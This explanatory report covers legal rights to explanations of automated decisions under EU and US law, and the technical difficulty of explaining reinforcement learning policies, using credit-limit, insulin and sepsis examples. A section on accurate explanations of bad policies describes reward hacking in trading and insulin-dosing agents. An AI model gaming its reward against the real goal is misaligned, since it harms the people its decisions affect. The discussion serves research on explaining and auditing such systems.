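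The CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically. The harder question, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, was whether a score is a decision. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly, relying on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. They held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

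SCHUFA did not lose the case outright. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the score had played a determining role, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for lawful automated decisions.

The judgment also matters for policies that officially only make recommendations. AlgoSoc reads it as bringing some partly automated decisions under Article 22. Its reach within a single organisation is less clear, because the CJEU was concerned about a gap that arises with three parties, and a bank that runs its own policy controls both the calculation and the decision. Still, if the bank's employees approve 99 of every 100 cuts the policy recommends, a customer can reasonably argue that the recommendation was the real decision. A patient could argue the same if a nurse approves every dose the policy recommends.

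### What the explanation must contain

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. It refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic to her, and the agency went to court, claiming that the logic was a trade secret.

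Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency then provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision before a Vienna court.

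The Vienna court asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

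In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, clearly enough for her to understand which data it used. The main purpose is to let her give her point of view and contest the decision.

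An organisation does not meet this standard by handing over an algorithm, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough. For a deep reinforcement learning policy, the equivalent would be sending the customer the network's weights, which might be millions of numbers. The duty to explain applies however complicated the system is.

The CJEU suggested, more usefully, that in a profiling case like CK's the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. The national court is free to accept or reject such an explanation, so an organisation cannot assume that one such statement will always be enough.

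When a decision comes from a learned policy, statements of this kind cannot reveal the effect of a design choice, such as the penalty in the insulin example, because they vary only the person's data. The phrase "procedure and principles" seems broad enough to cover what the designers trained a policy to maximise, but CK's case did not raise the question.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The CJEU held that if CK's actual profile differed from the result the agency had sent her, the agency had to explain the difference. Reasons taken from a second model that only imitates a bank's network may therefore not meet this requirement.

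An organisation also cannot withhold the explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the other customers' scores on the expert's list. This can limit what the person learns, but she should not be refused all information. The judges held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's general rule against access that would reveal a trade secret, because the interests have to be weighed case by case. A bank that buys its policy from a supplier should therefore have a contract that lets it show the supplier's confidential information to an authority.

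### Proposed changes to Article 22

The wording of Article 22 has not changed, although the European Commission proposed an amendment in November 2025. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. It would have made clear that an organisation can rely on the exceptions even when a human could have made the decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could then become lawful simply because a company had designed its service around it.

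National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have rejected the idea early. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have removed the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm summary, explains that under this position an organisation could treat an access request as excessive if it could demonstrate abusive intent, as with a stream of near-identical requests sent only to cause harm. A customer who sincerely wants to know why a bank cut her limit should not be affected.

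The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position in late October, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The amendment could return in the negotiations that follow, but for now Article 22 and the two judgments apply as before.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, covering the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if several conditions are met. The table shows whether the two main examples meet them.

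| Condition | Bank's policy cuts a credit limit | Hospital's policy recommends an insulin dose |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output | Met, even if an employee approved the cut | Met, even if a nurse approved the dose |
| Annex III lists the system as high-risk, outside critical infrastructure | Probably met, if the policy evaluates creditworthiness | Not met if the system is high-risk only as a medical device |
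| The decision has legal or similarly significant effects | Probably met for a large cut | Met if the dose could seriously harm the patient |
| The person considers the effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights adverse | Met if, for example, she believes the bank discriminated | Met if she believes the dose harmed her |
| No other EU law already gives her this right | Not met where the GDPR gives her the same right | Met if the nurse genuinely decided |

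Article 86 adds most to the GDPR through its first condition, which covers decisions based on the system's output even if they are not solely automated. AlgoSoc concludes that the article could fill a considerable gap, since in many organisations an algorithm advises and an official decides. Under the overlap rule in the last row, if the GDPR gives a person only part of what Article 86 provides, she can still use Article 86 for the rest.

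AlgoSoc is more worried about the second condition. Some systems in the Annex III areas are not classed as high-risk because they only do narrow or preparatory tasks, and an organisation could claim this exemption to avoid explaining its decisions. The exemption would be a poor defence for a credit-limit policy, because the Act does not extend it to systems that profile individuals.

The medical example fails on the second condition alone. Article 86 lists health first among the interests it protects, but it does not cover a dosing tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. It can cover emergency triage, because Annex III lists systems that prioritise emergency patients. A patient could therefore have a right under the Act to know why an AI system put her near the back of the queue, but not why another system recommended the dose that harmed her. If a nurse genuinely decided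 on the dose, the GDPR offers the patient little either, and she would have to rely on national medical law and her doctor's willingness to explain.

The start date of Article 86 is not obvious, but on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. The European Commission's online edition of the law, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 and shows no amendment to the article and no separate start date. Article 86 is also in the chapter on monitoring and remedies, while the postponed rules on classifying high-risk systems are in Chapter III.

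The right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A bank can therefore reasonably answer that the right cannot apply to any system before then. This reading seems more workable, but the text does not settle the question, and a customer who wants an explanation sooner would do better to rely on the GDPR where she can.

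### Credit notices in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for "adverse action" whether a person or a neural network made the decision. Cutting an existing customer's credit limit generally counts as adverse action. Exceptions include changes that affect all or substantially all accounts of the same class, and responses to default, late payment or inactivity on the account.

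The lender has 30 days after the cut to notify the customer. It can give the reasons in the notice or tell her that she may ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot just cite its internal standards or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the customer. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender must not leave out a principal one. It must name the real factor even if the customer cannot see how that factor relates to creditworthiness, but it does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. The customer may therefore learn a rule that is "nonintuitive", as Selbst and Barocas call it.

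For credit scores, the commentary describes ways to find the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed. Suppose those applicants average 40 points for length of credit history and 30 for existing debt, and an applicant scores 15 and 25. She is 25 points short on credit history and 5 short on debt, so the length of her credit history is the main reason.

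A deep reinforcement learning policy does not assign points to individual factors and has no pass mark. It compares the values of raising, keeping and cutting the credit limit. Regulation B permits other methods that produce substantially similar results, but a lender cannot easily show that the results are similar if it cannot apply the original method to its policy.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex algorithms in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 states that lenders cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to identify the specific reasons for a decision. Circular 2023-03 warns them not to pick the closest reason on the regulation's sample form when none of the listed reasons is accurate. In one example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops or what she buys. The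 CFPB said "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before relying on them. In November 2025 the agency also proposed changes to Regulation B, but these concerned discrimination and special credit programmes, not the content of notices. Withdrawing a circular would not remove the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted.

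### Three notices for one credit-limit cut

Suppose a bank trains a policy to maximise profit after defaults, and each month the policy can raise, keep or cut the limit on each of its credit cards. In March it cuts one customer's limit from 5,000 to 2,000. She has never missed a payment, but over three months her balance has risen from 40% to 85% of her old limit. She has also started paying a week later in the month, though still before the due date.

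The bank stored the data and the version of the network, so it can change one input and run the policy again. It finds that the policy would have kept the limit at 5,000 if her balance had been below 70% and everything else had stayed the same.

If no employee was involved, the GDPR applies, and the customer can ask for an explanation. The bank normally has a month to reply. Its reply could read as follows, with italics marking the parts the bank cannot truthfully complete.

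> Our automated system reduced your credit limit using your balance, your current limit, and the dates and amounts of your payments. Each month it compares raising, keeping and cutting your limit, and chooses the option it estimates will earn us the most after losses from unpaid debt. If your balance had been below 70% of your limit and everything else had been the same, we would not have reduced your limit. A higher balance counted against you because *(blank: the bank does not know why the network responds this way)*. We will restore your limit if *(blank: the bank cannot promise what the policy will choose next month)*. You can ask an employee to review this decision, give us your point of view and contest the decision.

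The network estimates profit and does not produce a separate probability of default. Its estimate for this customer may be lower because she seems likely to default, or because she seems likely to repay everything soon and stop paying interest. If the bank fills the first blank with "you are more likely to miss payments", it may be giving her a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

The second blank matters to a customer who wants to know what to do next. The 70% figure holds for her March data, but it may no longer hold if she repays part of the balance in April, because the repayment also changes her payment history and the bank may have retrained the network by then.

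Now suppose an employee reviewed the cut and genuinely decided whether to approve it. The GDPR's right probably no longer applies, so the customer would rely on Article 86, once it takes effect. The bank could send her this explanation:

> An AI system recommended reducing your credit limit, and an employee reviewed and approved it. The main elements of the decision were your balance, which had reached 85% of your limit, and *(blank: the bank does not know whether your later payment dates mattered enough to mention)*. The employee approved the recommendation because *(blank: nobody recorded a reason at the time)*.

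The bank could have avoided the last blank by asking the employee to write a sentence giving her reason when she approved the cut. If she now makes up a reason to complete the letter, the customer will receive an explanation of a judgment the employee may never have made.

In the United States, the bank would owe a notice whether or not an employee was involved. Leaving out the standard wording about discrimination and the contact details of the bank and its supervising agency, it might read:

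> We have reduced your credit limit from $5,000 to $2,000. The principal reasons are: (1) your balance was too high compared with your credit limit; (2) *(blank because the bank cannot establish whether the change in your payment dates was a principal reason)*.

Suppose the bank runs two more tests, which show why the second reason is difficult. With the balance at 85%, the policy cuts the limit even if the bank restores the old payment dates. With the balance at 75%, the policy cuts the limit if she pays on the new dates but keeps it if she pays on the old ones. The payment dates therefore affect the policy's choices, but restoring the old dates alone would not have changed this decision. The regulation requires the bank to include every principal reason, but it does not specify which of these tests should determine whether a reason is principal.

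## Why a learned policy's choices are hard to explain

In the credit-limit example, the bank had stored its data and could rerun its network, but it still could not explain why a higher balance counted against the customer. This is difficult partly because neural networks are complex. The rest of the difficulty comes from the kind of decision a policy makes, and would remain even if someone could interpret every number in the network.

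### What all neural networks share

A network that predicts defaults and a network that sets credit limits are opaque for the same reason. Each passes its inputs through a very large number of learned weights, and no single weight corresponds to a reason for the output. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) traces the lack of transparency in both cases to the use of black-box networks. Methods that score how much each input mattered to a prediction therefore also work, technically, on a policy's choice of action.

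Such scores cover only the present moment. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a game in which a software agent must pick up a key of any colour and open the lock of the same colour. The agent may move right because it picked up the blue key several moves ago and the blue lock lies several moves ahead. Highlighting parts of its current position shows neither the earlier pickup nor the lock it is heading for.

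A policy can be hard to explain even if it doesn't use a neural network. The AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, sorts patients into 750 groups by their condition and assigns each group one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The whole policy fits in a table, but the table lists only the recommended treatments, without the reasons for them. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the policy from intensive-care records and looked up a group whose readings were mostly normal. Doctors most often gave these patients 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor, while the policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor.

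### Reasons that lie in the future

A policy selects an action because of the rewards it predicts will follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's policy must keep or cut a customer's credit limit. Keeping the limit earns the bank 12 now and leads to a state worth 100. Cutting it earns 4 now and leads to a state worth 112. A state's worth is the total discounted reward the policy expects from that point on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

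Keep: 12 + 0.9 × 100 = 102

Cut: 4 + 0.9 × 112 = 104.8

The policy cuts the limit. With a discount factor of 0.5, keeping scores 12 + 50 = 62 and cutting scores 4 + 56 = 60, so the policy keeps it. The decision flips at a factor of two-thirds, where 12 + 100γ equals 4 + 112γ, although nothing about the customer has changed. (The 100 and 112 are themselves discounted sums, so retraining the network with a new factor would change them too. The example holds them fixed to isolate the effect on one step.)

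A ranked list of the customer's features would be identical in both cases, perhaps with her balance first, her payment dates second and her current limit third. It would leave out the immediate earnings, the predicted worth of each future and the discount factor, which together determined the decision. The table shows three other changes that would reverse the original decision for the same customer. In each row, the discount factor stays at 0.9 and only the listed change is made.

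| Change | Total for keeping | Total for cutting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 104.8 | Cut |
| Designers subtract 3 from the immediate reward for cutting | 102 | 101.8 | Keep |
| The bank stops the policy from restoring limits later, so the state after a cut is worth 105 | 102 | 98.5 | Keep |
| Another training run estimates the state after a cut at 108 | 102 | 101.2 | Keep |

Even the figure of 112 explains little, because it reduces a whole future to one number. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri and Russo, 2025) argues that this hides which outcomes are expected and when. The number also combines different kinds of reward. According to *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), reinforcement learning agents discard the qualitative details of their training, which makes it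 hard to recover a reason that people can understand. The bank therefore could not tell its customer whether likely defaults or lost interest had counted against her.

When researchers can inspect a model's predictions of what will happen, they sometimes find them wrong. The AI Clinician includes a model of how patients respond to treatment, and Ji and colleagues used it to simulate what would happen to a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. In two of five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors. In most of the five, she left while still on the drugs, whereas doctors would normally wean her off and monitor her first.

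The same thing happened across the wider group of patients. Among simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient on vasopressors, compared with 4.9% of such stays in the training records. The original researchers' data preparation probably contributed. They cut each record off after 20 four-hour steps and entered the patient's eventual survival or death as the next event, even if the patient was still in intensive care. The model could therefore learn that critically ill patients often leave at once. A faithful explanation of the woman's dose would have had to mention a predicted early discharge that no doctor would expect.

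The effect of an action depends on the actions that follow it, as Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues note in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021). According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021), an agent has to predict both its own future behaviour and how its environment will respond to explain an action.

In the credit example, the state after a cut might be worth 112 only because the policy would raise the limit again once the customer's balance fell. If the bank's employees reject most increases, that later increase usually won't happen, and 105 may be the better estimate. The policy would then be cutting limits for a reason that no longer holds, even though nobody had changed the network. Human review can therefore correct recommendations, but it can also invalidate the estimates behind them. The same could happen in a hospital if the policy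 chooses a dose expecting certain later doses to follow, and nurses regularly override those later doses.

### Settings the designers choose

Designers choose the discount factor, and their reasons may have little to do with the person affected. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) gives four reasons for discounting: people and animals prefer earlier rewards, it is better to invest money now than later, distant rewards are less certain, and the mathematics is easier. The mathematics is easier because a factor below 1 gives an endless series of rewards a finite total. If no step can earn more than 1, a factor of 0.9 caps the total at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. A bank customer might accept uncertainty about the distant future as a reason for cutting her credit limit, but mathematical convenience does not justify the cut.

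Discounting can also give a policy a goal that is not in the reward function. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a sepsis policy that receives 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with a discount factor of 0.95 for each four-hour step. Survival after 13 steps is then worth 100 × 0.95¹³, or about 51, while survival after 6 steps is worth about 74. The policy therefore has an incentive to shorten the stay. A death after 13 steps is also penalized less than a death after 6.

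*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a discount factor of 0.99, which would make this incentive much weaker. With the same rewards and steps, survival would be worth about 88 after 13 steps and 94 after 6.

The reward leaves designers even more room for choice. Many sepsis policies receive small rewards during treatment, based partly on the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts 1 for each point by which the score rises and 25 if the patient dies. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) subtracts 0.125 per point and 15 for a death. A death counts as much as 25 one-point rises under the first reward and 120 under the second, and designers cannot determine from patient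 records which ratio is right.

In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) describe the choice of such weights as largely ad hoc and warn that small changes to them can profoundly affect a policy. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that the cardiovascular component of the SOFA score depends on the vasopressor dose, so the treatment itself changes the score. A higher dose can count as worse organ failure even when the patient's blood pressure has improved.

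Predictive modelling involves these choices too, since someone has to decide how serious a false alarm is compared with a missed case. But developers can usually report the prediction separately from the decision people base on it. In a reinforcement learning policy, the designers' preferences are already part of the values the network learns.

### Accurate explanations of bad policies

If a reward poorly reflects what people want, a policy can do exactly what its explanation describes and still be wrong. Market making has well-documented examples. A market maker continually offers to buy and sell shares, and earns the difference between the two prices. If it buys 100 shares at 99.50 and sells them at 101.00, it makes 150. It generally tries to hold few shares, because it loses money on them if the price falls.

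Profit and loss, which seems the obvious reward for such a trader, also counts gains on the shares it holds. If it holds 1,000 shares and the price rises by 0.50, the reward is 500, more than three times the profit from the pair of trades. In *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner et al. (2018) tested this reward in a simulation built from historical share data. They found that it did not account for a market maker's specific objectives and often led to unstable learning and unsatisfactory results on new data.

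Their solution was to reduce the reward for speculative gains while counting speculative losses in full:

reward = profit and loss − max(0, η × shares held × price change)

With η set at 0.6, a gain of 500 on shares held counts as only 200, but a loss of 500 still counts as 500. This version produced higher and more consistent returns. The agent used a simpler method than a deep network, but *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) also warns that a reward based only on profit and loss encourages speculation and large holdings. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent rewarded only for profit and loss did much worse than others on both returns and control of its holdings.

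*Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making* (2020) compared seven rewards and found that each led to a different trading approach. One reward counted only changes in realised profit, the profit or loss an agent locks in by closing a position. Agents trained on it tended to hold positions for long periods, even through large losses on paper.

The agent probably holds losing positions because selling at a loss lowers this reward immediately, while holding does not. That explanation would be enough for a supervisor to understand the behaviour, and a better explanation method could not improve on it. But the agent would still be taking a risk that a market maker is supposed to avoid. To see this problem, the supervisor has to compare the reward with the firm's actual goal, and no explanation of a single trade includes that goal.

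Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward but poorly on the real goal. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine imperfect rewards in four simulated settings, and five produced policies that did worse on the real goal. In one setting, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, the reward measured the risk of dangerously low glucose, while the researchers defined the real goal as the lowest expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost the patient more overall.

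An explanation that the dose lowers the risk of a dangerous low would be accurate. Whether the policy is wrong depends on whose goal counts, and many patients would gladly pay for the lower risk. The patient and her doctor should make that decision, but the designers had already made it when they chose the reward. Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking when the reward and the real goal were strongly correlated, so showing that the two usually rise together does not rule it out.

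The fault can also lie in the actions that designers make available. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only care it could give. Explaining its recommendation by saying that the patient needed more care would have been accurate, even though the recommendation was bad. The overuse disappeared when the researchers let the policy choose fluids and vasopressors as well.

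### What the state leaves out

A policy can respond only to the information in its state, and a list of influential inputs can include only that information. The woman in the sepsis example had just had heart surgery, which the AI Clinician's state did not adequately capture. Ji and colleagues also examined a patient with advanced lung cancer. All five simulations predicted that he would be alive after 90 days, but he died of respiratory failure. His medical notes described the tumour, but the state consisted mainly of vital signs, laboratory results and previous treatment.

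An explanation might correctly list his blood pressure as the most important factor without showing the doctor that the policy had no information about the cancer. If the list looked sensible, she could assume the policy had taken the cancer into account. He, his family and his doctors later decided against further aggressive treatment. From then on, a reward based on survival would have been the wrong goal, even with a complete state.

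Some of the information in the state may also be out of date. Xu and colleagues note that a normal heart rate recorded 12 hours ago is not a reliable sign that a patient is stable now. They filled gaps in their own data by carrying the last recorded value forward. The problem could be worse if a policy also decided which tests to order. Riachi and colleagues warn that such a policy might avoid regular blood tests, because evidence of a worsening infection would reduce its reward.

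Spooner and Savani gave their trading agent six measures of the market, including recent volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. They acknowledge that the agent could only partly observe the market. A human trader who has just read about a takeover bid has information that none of those measures contains.

### Decisions without a correct answer

A model that detects tumours learns from scans labelled by experts, so its developers can compare each output with a known answer. A learned policy has no such label for each action, and Bekkemoen notes that feedback may not follow every decision. In the sepsis data used by Gottesman and colleagues, a patient could receive up to 20 treatment decisions before a single outcome, survival or death. They conclude that people can often judge only the whole series of decisions.

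Even that outcome depends on how a study defines it. The AI Clinician counts deaths within 90 days. Xu and colleagues base their standard outcome reward on whether the patient leaves intensive care alive, because they think a policy should be judged only on what it can control. If a patient leaves intensive care and dies on day 60, the same treatment gets −100 under the AI Clinician's definition and +100 under Xu and colleagues'.

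Explanations are harder to check when a policy makes a series of decisions. If a model misses a tumour, an investigator can look for the part of the scan that misled it, but if a sepsis patient dies after 20 decisions, the investigator first has to work out which of them, if any, was a mistake. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives this problem, delayed rewards and the dependence of each observation on earlier ones as reasons why so little research on explanation dealt with reinforcement learning.

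Two policies can also perform equally well and still disagree about a particular person, because there is no correct answer for each action. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks. In the last row of the credit-limit table, the second run estimates the value of the state after a cut as 108 instead of 112, less than 4% lower, and so keeps the limit. The two networks might still earn the bank the same profit across all customers.

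When two networks disagree about whether to cut a customer's credit limit, her features only partly explain the decision, because she would have kept her limit if the bank had used the other network. Predictive models can also vary in this way, but a policy's first action affects which states come later, so a small early difference can grow. The disagreement can be large. In one sepsis experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, policies that differed only in the random starting point for grouping patients agreed on about a quarter of treatments.

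A bank or hospital could respond by showing that the choice was close. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that presents several viable treatments instead of one and estimates how much confidence each deserves. This is more transparent about uncertainty than recommending a single dose, but someone still has to choose between the options and give a reason.

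### Questioning a policy and questioning a person

Human experts cannot fully state their reasons either, and a validator can test a policy much more thoroughly than she could test a person. She can repeat the kind of test the bank ran on its credit-limit policy thousands of times, which no hospital could do with a doctor. A policy with no randomness will also always give the same output for the same input.

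Ji and colleagues' work supports this reply. They simulated the AI Clinician's predictions for many patients and found that it predicted implausible discharges. A doctor with similar expectations might never have revealed them in her own account of her decisions. The reply is a good answer to the opacity that all neural networks share, because repeated testing can show how a network behaves even if nobody can follow its calculations.

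The reply is weaker when applied to the difficulties that sequential decisions add. Simulation showed what the AI Clinician predicted, but the researchers needed doctors and full medical notes to judge whether those predictions made sense. The AI Clinician also had an explicit model of how patients respond to treatment. Many deep reinforcement learning policies learn values directly, without such a model. A bank could query its network repeatedly and get 112 each time without learning what events that number represents. The bank could build a separate model to simulate those events, but the new model's predictions might not match whatever led the network to 112.

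Questions about a policy's goals are even harder to answer. Riachi and colleagues observe that patients usually trust that a practitioner wants to improve their health. A colleague can ask a doctor what she is trying to achieve, and the doctor can change the treatment when she learns that the patient prefers comfort to further treatment. A validator has to look for a policy's goals in the development records, if the developers kept them.

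Also, only people with access to the policy can query it as often as they like. The customer whose limit fell from 5,000 to 2,000 cannot run the bank's network, so she has to rely on the queries the bank chose to run.

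## Explanations produced after training

A post-hoc explanation method queries a trained policy many times and turns the results into something a person can interpret, such as a heat map, a ranking of measurements or a short video of the policy at work. Most of these methods leave the network unchanged, so a bank or hospital can apply them to a policy it already has, but someone still has to check that the explanation matches the policy.

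### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

Suppose an insulin policy recommends a large dose, and a chart shows the patient's glucose as the main factor. The explanation is faithful if glucose really determined the dose, plausible if it sounds right to a doctor, and useful if it helps the doctor do something better, such as catching a bad recommendation.

Each property needs its own test. An auditor can check faithfulness by changing the glucose reading and rerunning the network. To check plausibility, she can ask doctors whether the chart makes sense. To check usefulness, she can give doctors a set of recommendations, some of them wrong, and count how many wrong ones they catch with and without the chart.

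An explanation that does well on one test may do poorly on the others. Most doctors would accept glucose as the reason for almost any insulin dose, even one that the network based on something else. For the patient whose lung cancer was missing from the AI Clinician's state, an accurate list of readings would have been faithful and plausible but not useful.

Plausibility is the easiest property to achieve and the riskiest to rely on, because people rarely investigate an explanation that sounds right.

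### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of the input most affected the choice of action. Researchers widely use these maps for image classifiers, and they make them for game-playing policies in much the same way. One common method blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the network on the altered image and records how much its scores for the possible actions change. After repeating this for every patch, it colours each patch by the size of the change. Another method hides whole objects, such as an enemy, and records the change in the Q-values. For a patient record, the equivalent is to replace one measurement at a time, perhaps with its average, and record how much the Q-values of the possible doses change.

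The altered inputs are a weakness of the method. Games never display blurred patches, and Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that a network's output may not be well defined for such images. Replacing a septic patient's lactate reading with an average value while leaving her blood pressure dangerously low creates a similar problem, because the network may have been trained on few such patients.

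Atrey and colleagues tested several claims that people might draw from saliency maps. One concerns the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Saliency maps can be bright around a tunnel, a gap in the wall that lets the ball reach the top layers, and a popular interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. The researchers used a version of the game that let them set the position of every object, so the game could have produced each of their altered images. The tunnel became less bright when they shifted the bricks to the left and brighter when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's location and was poor evidence that the agent was aiming at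 it.

Their second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the maps often highlighted the score displayed on the screen. The researchers tampered with this display in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers every few steps. The agent earned fewer points, by an amount that depended on the type of tampering, but the display stayed about as bright on the maps. The maps correctly marked the display as important but gave almost no information about how it affected the agent. In the third test, enemies near the player seemed brighter on the maps to someone watching the game. The researchers found no substantial link between distance and brightness, either in measurements over 1,000 frames or in further tests in which they moved the enemies.

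Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They concluded that the maps can help researchers explore ideas about an agent but cannot explain its behaviour on their own. Their experiments show that a sensible reading of a map can easily be wrong, but they covered only two games and one type of agent, so they do not show that every map misleads.

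They recommend that each claim specify what is salient, what the agent has learned from it, and what the agent does as a result, so that an experiment could refute the claim. For a sepsis policy, a claim might be that lactate is salient because the policy has learned to recognise poor circulation, so it gives a higher vasopressor dose when circulation worsens. A validator could test this by changing lactate and the related readings together in many stored records.

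### Shapley values

Changing one measurement at a time can miss factors that matter only in combination. Shapley values, which come from game theory, take every combination into account. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a 100-seat parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two do, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

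To explain a policy, the features of the state take the place of the parties. The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set C of features that excludes i. v(C) is the result, such as the probability that a policy cuts a credit limit, when only the features in C are known. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set, and the first bracket weights that contribution so that φᵢ is the average over every order in which the features could be added. The φᵢ of all the features add up to the difference between the result with every feature known and the result with none known.

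A network cannot run with an input missing, so an unknown feature needs a replacement value, and the choice of value can change the answer. The simplest approach is to use the value from a reference customer. The table shows this approach for the customer whose credit limit the bank cut when her balance had reached 85% of that limit and she had started paying later in the month. A 1 means that the policy cuts the limit, and a 0 means that it keeps the limit unchanged.

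| Reference customer | Neither feature known | Balance known | Dates known | Both known | Shapley value of balance | Shapley value of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% balance, old dates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% balance, old dates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the second reference customer, the balance contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added after the payment dates, so its average is 0.5. The payment dates also average 0.5. Both rows are correct for the same network and customer. The first row compares her with herself three months earlier, which makes the balance the only reason for the cut, while the second compares her with a borderline customer, which makes the balance and the payment dates equally important.

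The second row is closer to the Regulation B commentary's comparison with applicants who were barely approved. A bank that uses Shapley values should choose its reference customer in advance and record why. Otherwise it could pick whichever one gives the more convenient reason.

Beechey and colleagues mainly use a different approach, which averages the policy's behaviour over the states it visits that match the known features. This avoids impossible combinations of features, but it can give credit to a feature that the policy ignores. In their example, a self-driving car follows the arrows on two road signs. The sign pointing right always shows 10 miles and the sign pointing left always shows 2, so the distance alone is enough to predict the turn. The distance therefore gets as much credit as the arrow, although the car never uses it. A lender with the same problem could tell a customer that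 it refused her because of a factor it had not considered.

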